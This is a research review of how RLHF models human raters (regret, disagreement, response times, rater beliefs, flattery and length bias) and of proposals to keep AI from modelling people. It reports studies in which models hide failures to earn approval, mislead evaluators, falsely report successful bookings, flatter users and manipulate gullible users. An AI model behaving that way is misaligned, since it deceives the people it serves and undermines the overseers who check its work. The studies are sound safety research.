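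In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, one path goes two steps towards the goal and another goes two steps away from it. Both paths have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that choices will split evenly between them. But the regret is 0 for the first path and 4 for the second, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first path.

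In the 1,812 comparisons from the delivery game, the regret model had an average log loss of 0.57 and the standard model 0.62, against 0.69 for guessing. They therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of 57% and 54%, respectively. With about 180 or more training comparisons, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 91, the regret model did so more often, so its main advantage was that it needed less data.

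Knox and colleagues collected extra comparisons specifically to help the standard model, and without them its policies did worse than random moves. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between paths of equal length, but it can change whether the best policy reaches the goal. If each step added 1 to the reward instead of subtracting 1, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever.

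This improvement mostly disappears for chatbots. Developers usually treat a whole reply as one step, and both replies start from the same prompt, so V(start) cancels and the two models rank the replies identically. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* makes the same point about single-step feedback. The difference should matter more for agents that take many steps.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the developer assumes they add up rewards. In the paper's example, the developer would learn a "reward" of 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. An agent that maximised this would still reach the goal. But if the goal moved, the agent would keep heading for the old location, because these numbers reflect the best route in the old environment, not the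 actual reward for each step.

### Fitting people to the model

Developers can also keep the same human model and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways in the delivery game. They showed people each path's summed reward or regret, taught them to calculate it, or changed only the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers instead asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to add up rewards, or which path "reflects better decision-making" to encourage them to judge regret.

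The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended model, without and with each intervention.

| Intervention | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it, then testing in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

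Showing the number is impractical outside an experiment, because calculating it requires the true reward. Teaching is practical, and it had large effects for summed reward but smaller ones for regret, partly because people's untrained choices already fitted the regret model better. The researchers suspect that the regret training didn't carry over to the new game because of fatigue, since people who received it had more trouble concentrating. The groups were also small, and the significance tests treated several hundred comparisons from about ten people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

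Most of these interventions also produced near-optimal driving more often, but teaching people to add up rewards and then testing them in the same game did not. Although their choices fitted the model much better, the learned reward was still poor. The researchers think the data lacked the comparisons needed to rule out a constant added to the reward at every step. In a version of the game with random outcomes, changing the question had no significant effect in the intended direction.

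People taught to judge by regret said they usually agreed with the rule, rating their agreement 6.3 out of 7. Those taught to judge by summed reward rated theirs 4.2, so some of them were probably setting their own judgement aside. This did no harm in the game, where the researchers had assigned the reward. If raters were judging by their own values, training could make their answers more consistent but less accurate.

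### Raters who disagree

RLHF pools comparisons from many people into one reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input "hidden context", such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others.

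Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favour the answer without it, so the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a reward 1.39 higher. A better model of human error wouldn't help, because every user in this example chooses the answer that is better for them.

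Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons like these, however many it has. The Bradley–Terry model does recover it if hidden context makes each option's value vary independently and with the same spread. Ordinary random error fits this condition, so it distorts the ranking much less than a minority with strong feelings does.

Their alternative gives each response a distribution of values instead of a single one. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

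P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks a response that raters are likely to disagree about. A second version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed values.

The researchers tested both on real comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of them by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the combined models weren't told which. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious versions score a response by the first percentile of its distribution, so they penalise disagreement.

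| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

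Without the cautious scoring rule, the richer models gave the harmful answer the higher score more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from that rule, which the standard model can't use because it doesn't estimate a spread. These results support using information about disagreement, but they don't show that the richer models recover average preferences better. The researchers also measured only the reward models' scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

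Caution wouldn't necessarily help the low-income students either. If leaving out the grant counts as 0 for everyone, the worst result of mentioning it is −1, so a cautious model leaves it out. If leaving it out instead counts as −10 for low-income students and mentioning it counts as 0, a cautious model mentions it. Both descriptions predict the same comparisons, because comparisons depend only on differences in value.

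When one group supplies enough of the data, the reward model can adopt that group's ranking completely. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, show that the threshold is at most 80% of the data when there are five possible behaviours. They also trained a reward model on pooled data from simulated users of a virtual robot, where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model gave too much reward to the majority's preferred speed, but it still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour because every simulated user cared about safety.

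Describing responses in more detail doesn't resolve disagreement among raters. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three responses where two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. A reward model that doesn't distinguish A from C avoids the cycle but loses information about both. In tests on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, more detailed descriptions lost less information but increased the error from disagreement. Total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

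If a more detailed description keeps everything in the simpler one, it still allows every reward the simpler one allows, so extra detail can't raise the total error with unlimited data and a perfect fit. The increase in error at high levels of detail presumably comes from limits on fitting the reward, so it isn't a reason to think that raters' disagreements make a detailed description harmful in itself.

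### Strength of preference

A comparison shows which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Knowing the strength of preferences can also reveal more about the ranking. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C.

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. One approach, used by Li and colleagues (2024), fits a psychological model in which evidence builds up until the person decides. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), such methods often need repeated questions or a fixed set of options, which large RLHF datasets don't have. Its method uses only the order of response times, usually within one rater's answers, because some people are slower than others.

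For each comparison i, let s_i be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The probability that comparison i has the fastest response in its group is

P(i is fastest) = exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ exp(s_j))

The sum covers every comparison in the group. The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with no difference in reward, which always comes last. The method applies the same rule to the remaining comparisons to find the second fastest, and so on. For a group of one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

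With simulated raters, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four judgements of each pair. Response times didn't help on this dataset. The researchers suggest this is because raters also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which took time unrelated to the strength of their preference.

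Agreement among the four raters worked better as a measure of preference strength than their own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear. Using agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points and matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using the raters' statements added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

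Even random strength rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline on held-out MultiPref comparisons, so part of the gain there came from the training method and not from information about raters. Random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2, which makes the 3.0-point gain on that benchmark more convincing.

Agreement among raters doesn't show how strong their preferences are, though. A three-to-one split could come from four people with weak preferences or from one person who strongly disagrees with the other three. In the Pell Grant example, treating agreement as strength would reinforce the majority's mild preference. Better scores on a reward model test don't show which interpretation is right, because the test doesn't measure how much each rater cares.

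### What raters could see and believed

Raters also make mistakes because they see only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that fails to install some software. The assistant can leave the error message in the log or hide it. A rater who sees a clean log has to guess whether the installation worked.

Lang and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model but assume the rater compares the logs' expected values. A log's expected value is the average value of everything that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is.

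For instance, suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error 0, and a failure with a hidden error −1. If raters think a clean log means success 80% of the time, they would value a clean log at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it gives a reward of 7.8 to every installation with a clean log, including failed ones. Training on this reward would encourage the assistant to hide errors.

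A developer who knew the rater's beliefs would recognise 7.8 as an average and not as the value of a hidden failure, but still couldn't work out both values from it. Success could be worth 10 and a hidden failure −1, or success could be worth 9 and a hidden failure 3, in which case the assistant should still hide errors. A second log that the rater interpreted differently could show which pair is right. For example, if the log included a successful test of the software, the rater might be 99% sure that the installation had worked. The rating would then be 9.89 under the first pair of values and 8.94 under the second.

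Lang and colleagues prove that some ambiguity can remain even when a developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. In some tasks it disappears, but in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad behaviour. Their proof-of-concept experiments suggest that modelling what raters can see sometimes improves performance. In practice, it is hard to know what raters believe, because a developer can record what was on a rater's screen but not what the rater concluded from it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the modelling of evaluators' beliefs to supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

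### Long and flattering answers

Raters may prefer an answer because it is long or because it agrees with them. A bias-aware model could add a term for length:

log-odds of choosing A over B = R(A) − R(B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when it has 100 extra words, the length bias b is about 0.41 per 100 words. The developer could estimate b and leave it out of the reward, but would have to know which answers are equally good. If extra words often contain useful information, leaving out a carelessly estimated b would remove a real preference along with the bias.

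Some training methods correct for length without modelling raters. Raheja and Pochhi describe Simple Preference Optimisation (SimPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons. SimPO scores each answer by the average log probability of its tokens (the short pieces of text the model produces), whereas similar methods use the total. This addresses a bias towards long answers, but it doesn't determine how much of raters' preference for length was a mistake.

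One way to handle flattery is to lower β for suspicious comparisons, as Horter and colleagues do. A model of the bias itself would instead give different weight to choosing and rejecting the flattering answer. Suppose flattery adds 1 to an answer's appeal, and the flattering answer is equally likely to be 1 better or 1 worse than its rival. With β = 1, choosing it multiplies the odds that it is better by only 1.8, while rejecting it multiplies the odds that it is worse by 4.2. The Bradley–Terry model would give 2.7 in both cases. Lowering β weakens both kinds of evidence, even though rejecting a flattering answer is unusually strong evidence against it.

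The best correction also depends on why the rater liked the answer. A rater who wants the truth may choose an answer that repeats their own false belief because they think it's correct. A model of their beliefs could recover their preference for the truth. Another rater may know the answer is wrong but enjoy being agreed with. Their choices alone can't show whether that enjoyment should count.

### Building loss aversion into the objective

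Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO) also uses psychology, but for a different purpose. According to Raheja and Pochhi, KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, and its training objective treats the two asymmetrically to reflect loss aversion, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

As a simplified example, suppose people label a certain kind of answer good 60% of the time and bad 40% of the time. If a good label counts as +1 and a bad label as −1, the answer averages +0.2. If bad labels count double, it averages −0.2, so training would discourage it. Someone who considered loss aversion a mistake would want to remove its effect on the labels, but this objective builds it into the language model's behavior.

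Ethayarajh and colleagues, who introduced KTO in 2024, reported that it matched or beat comparison-based methods on language models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This is good evidence that KTO is a useful training method, but not that it recovers preferences better, because people could like the results of a method that caters to their biases. Whether catering to loss aversion is wrong depends on whether people's stronger dislike of bad answers is an error or part of what they want.

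### Comparisons at the scale of language models

The studies of disagreement and preference strength provide the most direct tests of richer rater models in RLHF. Both trained language models as reward models on real people's choices and reported improvements over the Bradley–Terry model. But they used different data and tests, so their gains can't be compared directly. Kaufmann and colleagues came closest to a head-to-head test, evaluating response times, stated strength and agreement on the same comparisons with the same ranking method. They left tests of the resulting language models in large-scale RLHF to future work.

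None of these studies compares models of regret, disagreement, response time and beliefs in the same language model. Their gains didn't come from a detailed theory of human error. Measuring agreement between raters required several judgements of each pair, and reducing harmful answers required using the reward cautiously. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to collect more informative judgements than to model each rater in more detail, although these studies didn't compare the costs directly.

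### Written principles

Leading laboratories also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes a document it uses in training, which mostly explains the reasons for its principles but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI (2026), in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises its guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest evidence of what people value, but expects models to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

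Written principles can specify which influences on people's choices should count, which comparisons can't do. Under a rule against flattery, for example, a developer would disregard raters' enjoyment of agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann said observers need normative assumptions of this kind. But the developer makes this assumption, and the people whose preferences the system is meant to serve may disagree with it.

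Developers who rely on principles still need to understand their raters. Lang and colleagues use shared guidelines to justify modelling a single evaluator with fixed values, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which raters interpreted the same principles differently. They also cite experiments in which people changed their judgements because they thought their answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it the norms they wanted. A developer who treated those answers as ordinary preferences would misread them. Principles can also conflict, and a rater's choice then depends on which one they had in mind, as in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

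## Whether accurate inference needs the models of people that safety proposals would exclude

A developer who knows what raters overlook can allow for it when interpreting their choices, but an AI system with the same knowledge could use it to get them to approve bad work. Partly for this reason, some safety researchers would like advanced AI to model people very little or not at all. That conflicts with preference inference, because every method needs some model of people.

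### Proposals to limit what AI learns about people

"Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which could not model any mind in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows. The restriction covers people, other AI systems, distant superintelligences and parts of the genie itself. The genie could still understand physical objects and technology extremely well, and Yudkowsky thinks that might be enough for some world-changing achievements.

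The whitelist could still include some human models, but they would have to be simple enough that they clearly weren't sapient. The system would also need to reliably detect when it was modelling a person, including when it was modelling something that people affect. Arbital suggests a possible exception for a better model of what the programmers intend, as long as it isn't good enough to manipulate them. In one version, human monitors would approve each new subject before the system modelled it, which could overwhelm them if the system opened a new area of human modelling every second.

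Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, ask only for more practical research on AI that works without human models, alongside research on AI that uses them, and they say their arguments are not meant to be decisive. But they define human models broadly, to include anything a system learns from people's choices, approval or behaviour to capture what those people value. This definition therefore covers the reward models in RLHF and the assumptions about human error that developers use to fit them.

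In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a third possibility, called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to make sure it wasn't modelling anything else. Without detailed models of human behaviour, the system should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger was comparing many proposals and did not single this one out as the best.

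### A weaker check on the results

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after a short look. In their example, engineers ask an advanced AI to design a city's transit system, first testing it on invented cities, where its designs look good. The designs probably are good if the AI knows about transport but not about people, but if it has learned what people approve of, it may have found designs that suit the reviewers better than the passengers.

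Suppose half of the designs a system might produce are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of approved designs are good. If the system learns to make its bad designs look convincing, so that reviewers approve 80% of them, only 53% of approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the exam score a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

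Even if a system has no human models, developers will adjust it and try again when reviewers reject a design, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it operates only between versions of the system, whereas a system that models approval can optimise for it constantly.

### Manipulation and oversight

A good psychological model would also help a system hide what it was doing, find mistakes in people's security measures or manipulate people directly. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, Garrabrant gave what had become the main reason for concern. Someone inspecting an AI's internal workings might be able to tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. A rule against all modelling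 of people would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation.

Shah replied that systems model people to different degrees, depending mainly on the task. A system that solves physics problems needs to know little about people, even if people supply its feedback, while one that does sales or marketing needs to know a lot. Garrabrant pointed out that people often also need to oversee how a system reaches its answers. The two agreed that feedback on reasoning teaches the system more about the overseers than feedback on results does, because probably no standard of good reasoning is independent of people. Shah guessed, for illustration, that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a marketing system only 1% more.

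Excluding human models has a serious drawback, because developers might have to give up supervising how the system reasons. Without that supervision, the system might learn to reason in ways nobody understood. Garrabrant regarded this as a different kind of risk from manipulation and wanted research on both. Shah thought the supervised approach was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah also expected the protection from excluding human models to weaken as systems became more capable, because a very capable science system seeking more resources would benefit from learning about people and could do so quickly.

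Their disagreement depends mostly on how good oversight can become. If inspectors could reliably recognise manipulation, there would be little reason to exclude models of people that make a system more useful. If they can't, a system that knows little about people is safer, at least until it becomes capable enough to learn about them on its own.

### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

Some errors are worse if a system models what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a program that pursues the negative of its intended goal. If the goal was solving puzzles, the system avoids solving them, but if it was a detailed account of human welfare, the system might try to make people's lives as bad as possible. Preference inference could cause the same error without a coding mistake, because behaviour alone can't distinguish a reward from its exact opposite. People could also try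 to control a system that pursues human values by threatening to harm what it values.

Detailed models of people might also have moral status. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of morally relevant beings inside a computer "mind crime". If a system predicts someone's reaction to an injury by simulating them in enough detail, the simulation might suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that modelling people makes this more likely, since a model of a person may share whatever makes people matter morally. Arbital proposes a "nonperson predicate", a test to certify that a computation is not a person. The test would have to withstand attempts to find loopholes and still approve enough computations for the AI to be useful.

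Kumar and Garrabrant mention a related risk. Because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might contain parts that pursue goals of their own. They think human models increase this risk only slightly.

### The cost of leaving people out

A system that doesn't model people needs someone else to turn their wishes into a precise task. Explicit instructions tend to omit things people care about, which is why researchers turned to preference inference. Even if the system solved a well-defined problem, such as how to build things atom by atom, people would still have to use the solution well. Hubinger adds that a system unable to think about people can't help align other AI systems with them, so it could speed up the development of powerful AI without making it safer. Garrabrant suggests that such a system might help in other ways, such as by developing brain scanning, but considers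 this path also unlikely to succeed.

A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also thought that if an otherwise safe AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something else must be deeply wrong with it. This is a good objection to treating the restriction as a complete solution. It is a weaker objection to using the restriction as a backup safeguard, because a backup is most useful when something else has gone wrong unnoticed.

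It may also be impossible to exclude information about people. The transit system is for passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers of language models train them on human text.

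In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described the same uses of AI but gave the users different motives. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text.

In the main experiment, copies of a language model trained entirely on one kind of document played a game in which they could send up to $10 to a partner who might return some of it. The copies that had read about exploitative users saw a record of a partner who had returned very little. They sent $0.08 on average if the partner was a person, but $7.19 if a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The difference was smaller for a second language model, which sent $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to a device.

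Developers might therefore have to filter a system's training text very thoroughly to avoid giving it unintended expectations about people. But Qwen's earlier training had already covered a great deal about people, so the 1% result doesn't show how much a system trained only on physics would pick up from a few stray documents.

### What language models infer about their users

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a language model's "user model" as the inferences it makes about the user during a conversation. For example, if a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym, the model might infer that the user is a man.

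Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences in a version of Llama 2. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the user's age, gender, education and social class from the model's internal activity. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations not used to train them. But language models wrote all the conversations and were instructed to make these traits apparent. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the wording of the conversations predicts the traits almost as well as the internal activity does. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model had inferred the traits or only retained the words.

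Changing the internal activity provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues shifted this activity towards one kind of user or another, then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the users. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the 30 questions about each trait. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

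Inferences from ordinary conversations seem weaker. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the language model Kimi guessed the user's gender correctly 58.6% of the time, against 49.8% for a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. For education, its accuracy was 33.0%, far below the baseline's 59.7%. Probes of two other models usually beat the baseline, though only in some of the later layers.

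What a language model assumes the user wants matters more for preference inference. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked several models to describe what was on the user's mind. On requests for personal advice and similar questions, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. The researchers found internal activity associated with these assumptions and made the models less sycophantic by changing it. In a separate study, people expected more objective answers from an AI than from another person asked the same question. Cheng and colleagues argue that language models miss this difference because they learned from conversations between people.

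If that is right, these models flatter users partly because they model humans inaccurately, and a more accurate model of humans would reduce the flattery. But a system's behavior depends on its goals as well as its beliefs about the user, so assuming that someone wants validation doesn't always lead to flattery. In the *Social Priors* experiments, the copies trained on documents about exploitative users were the most likely to assume that users wanted validation, yet their replies were the least sycophantic. They also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests.

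### Learning to exploit raters

A system might also learn to mislead people without anyone giving it a model of their psychology. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models' work was barely more likely to be correct.

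In one version of the story task, the evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their approval could therefore have multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by at most 2.4 before training and 1.5 afterwards, even if they had approved every correct answer. Kumar and Garrabrant had predicted this kind of weaker check. The question-answering model learned to invent or select evidence for its answers, and the programming model learned to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

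*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems with this experiment. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had a clear answer, and the reward model never saw the stories. The language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two versions of the story task with full stories and a newer language model, among other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the language model gaining reward while becoming less accurate.

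When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information as part of a realistic design.

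These criticisms greatly weaken the evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The experiment is still informative about models of people, because the evaluators were real people who approved more wrong answers. When sounding convincing was the easiest way to earn reward, training produced answers that sounded convincing.

In the story task, the reward came from a model of human judgements, which is a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition. The programming task used a much simpler rule, which rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because they had noticed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The rule contains almost no psychology, but optimising for it produced the largest rise in approval, 14.3 points.

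Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool returned an error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from making the trip. In a therapy-like task, background information hinted at whether each user was gullible or independent, and only the gullible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the others appropriate advice.

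The chatbot needed to detect only one fact about each user, and it learned in training how to act on that fact. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and the hints were probably clearer than in real conversations. However, Chandna and colleagues, who were sceptical of the earlier experiment, accept that training on user feedback has made deployed systems mislead people. Carroll worked on both papers.

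Explicit knowledge of a person can still help a great deal. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 on a task that required persuading someone to choose one of three policies by revealing selected facts. o3 did very well when told what the other person knew and valued. When it had to find this out itself, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. This supports keeping such information away from a system that might misuse it, although o3 is now an old model and newer ones may be better at finding it out.

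Moore also suggests that language models can persuade people through rhetoric, without working out what a particular person thinks. Some influence doesn't depend on a model of people at all. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes small changes to images that altered how artificial neural networks classified them. The same changes biased people's judgements of which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat, for example.

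### What each human model could reveal

Excluding human models would therefore reduce the risk of manipulation without removing it. The protection lost by allowing a human model depends on what the model contains and what the system can do with it.

| What the human model contains | How a system could misuse it |
|---|---|
| One noise parameter | Identify people who choose carelessly |
| A discount rate | Time an offer so that someone accepts it and later regrets it |
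| A search depth | Place a drawback further ahead than the person looks |
| A few attention parameters | Put an error where the person is unlikely to notice it |
| A rater's beliefs about what the AI did | Work out when hiding a failure would pay |
| A network trained on millions of choices | Hard to predict, because nobody can list what it has learned |

Every model except Centaur, the language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, would easily meet Yudkowsky's requirement that a whitelisted model not be sapient. A discount rate is not a person, and a program that looks three steps ahead in a maze is no more a person than a simple chess program is. Centaur is much harder to judge. It also retains much of what Llama 3.1 learned from ordinary text, so listing it as a model of simple choices would leave out most of its contents. But excluding Centaur from a system that is already a language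 model would remove little of that system's knowledge of people.

The small models mostly describe how someone chooses among options and contain nothing about which arguments would change the person's mind, so they are much less useful for persuasion than a system that can predict how someone will respond to a conversation. But a system that controls the options can influence people without persuading them. In the earlier gym example, someone with a discount rate of k = 1 would pay almost 2 for a membership and never exercise, while someone with k = 0.5 would exercise. A gym that knew these rates could advertise to people who would pay and stay at home. Similarly, a model of how people compare trips to Paris and London could help a travel agent choose a third trip that nobody wants but that makes one of the others look better.

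The number of parameters in a human model is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In Lang and colleagues' example of the failed software installation, an assistant that knew only how often raters take a clean log to mean success could work out that hiding the error would raise its ratings. The rule of two easy tests was about as simple. Anyone drawing up a whitelist would have to consider whom the human model describes as well as how detailed it is. A model of how far ahead a driver plans is fairly safe in a navigation system, but the same kind of model would be dangerous in a system whose work the driver has to check.

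A simple human model can also leave a system with more harmful information than a richer one. A developer who assumes that raters' errors are random builds their liking for flattery into the reward, while one who models this bias can leave it out. A model of raters' beliefs can also help the developer avoid rewarding hidden failures. Banning the richer model while still learning rewards from people would leave information about their weaknesses in the reward, where the system would act on it.

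Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that human modelling should be done very well or not at all. This is probably too strict for narrow tasks, where an approximate model of a bias often prevented the worst errors in simulations. But it is a good warning about large reward models trained on approval, which contain a lot of information about people but do little to separate people's preferences from their mistakes.

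### Keeping the human model apart

A developer could use a human model to infer a reward, then delete the model and give only the reward to the system that acts. This would work well against mind crime if the human model was small. It wouldn't help if the developer trained the system with detailed simulated people, as in the proposal to have language models play a chatbot's users, because any harm to the simulations would already have happened. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about unexpected agents, and bounded-planning models do contain a small program that pursues a goal. However, the developer writes this program and can limit how long it runs.

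Separation would help less with manipulation, because the reward describes what people value, which was part of the information that made o3 persuasive. A system that kept receiving feedback from people could also relearn their weaknesses, as the chatbot did with gullible users. Separation is most useful for a system that has little contact with people and gets its feedback from measured results. For example, a developer could infer how much passengers dislike changing trains, give that number to a route-planning program, and judge the program by journey times and numbers of changes.

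The reviewers would still not be fully independent. Any human error the developer failed to model would remain in the reward, and reviewers would probably make the same error when checking the system's work. Using different reviewers or measuring the results directly would help more than deleting the human model.

Separation doesn't reduce the danger of a reversed goal, because the reward contains the human values that a sign error would turn against people. Inferring only a few quantities for one task would limit the damage. A program with the wrong sign on the value of changing trains would plan terrible journeys, but it wouldn't have enough information about people's lives to harm them in other ways.

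Narrow models may be enough for many of these uses. In the simulations, much of the improvement in inferred rewards came from fitting β and correcting for one known bias, both of which add only a few parameters. Assistants that work closely with people are harder to build without detailed models of them. The Minecraft assistant had to infer a new building plan from each person's actions as it worked, so its developers couldn't finish the inference beforehand and remove what it had learned about people. Its training also relied on a detailed model of human players because simpler ones had worked less well.

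A developer could give such an assistant a separate program that interprets the person's actions and passes on only the estimated plan. That would keep the details of the human model out of the part that acts. But the assistant would still see how people responded to its help, and the developer would need a way to check that it wasn't using those responses to build a second, more detailed model of them. Yudkowsky's whitelist requires the same check, and a simpler human model doesn't make the check easier.
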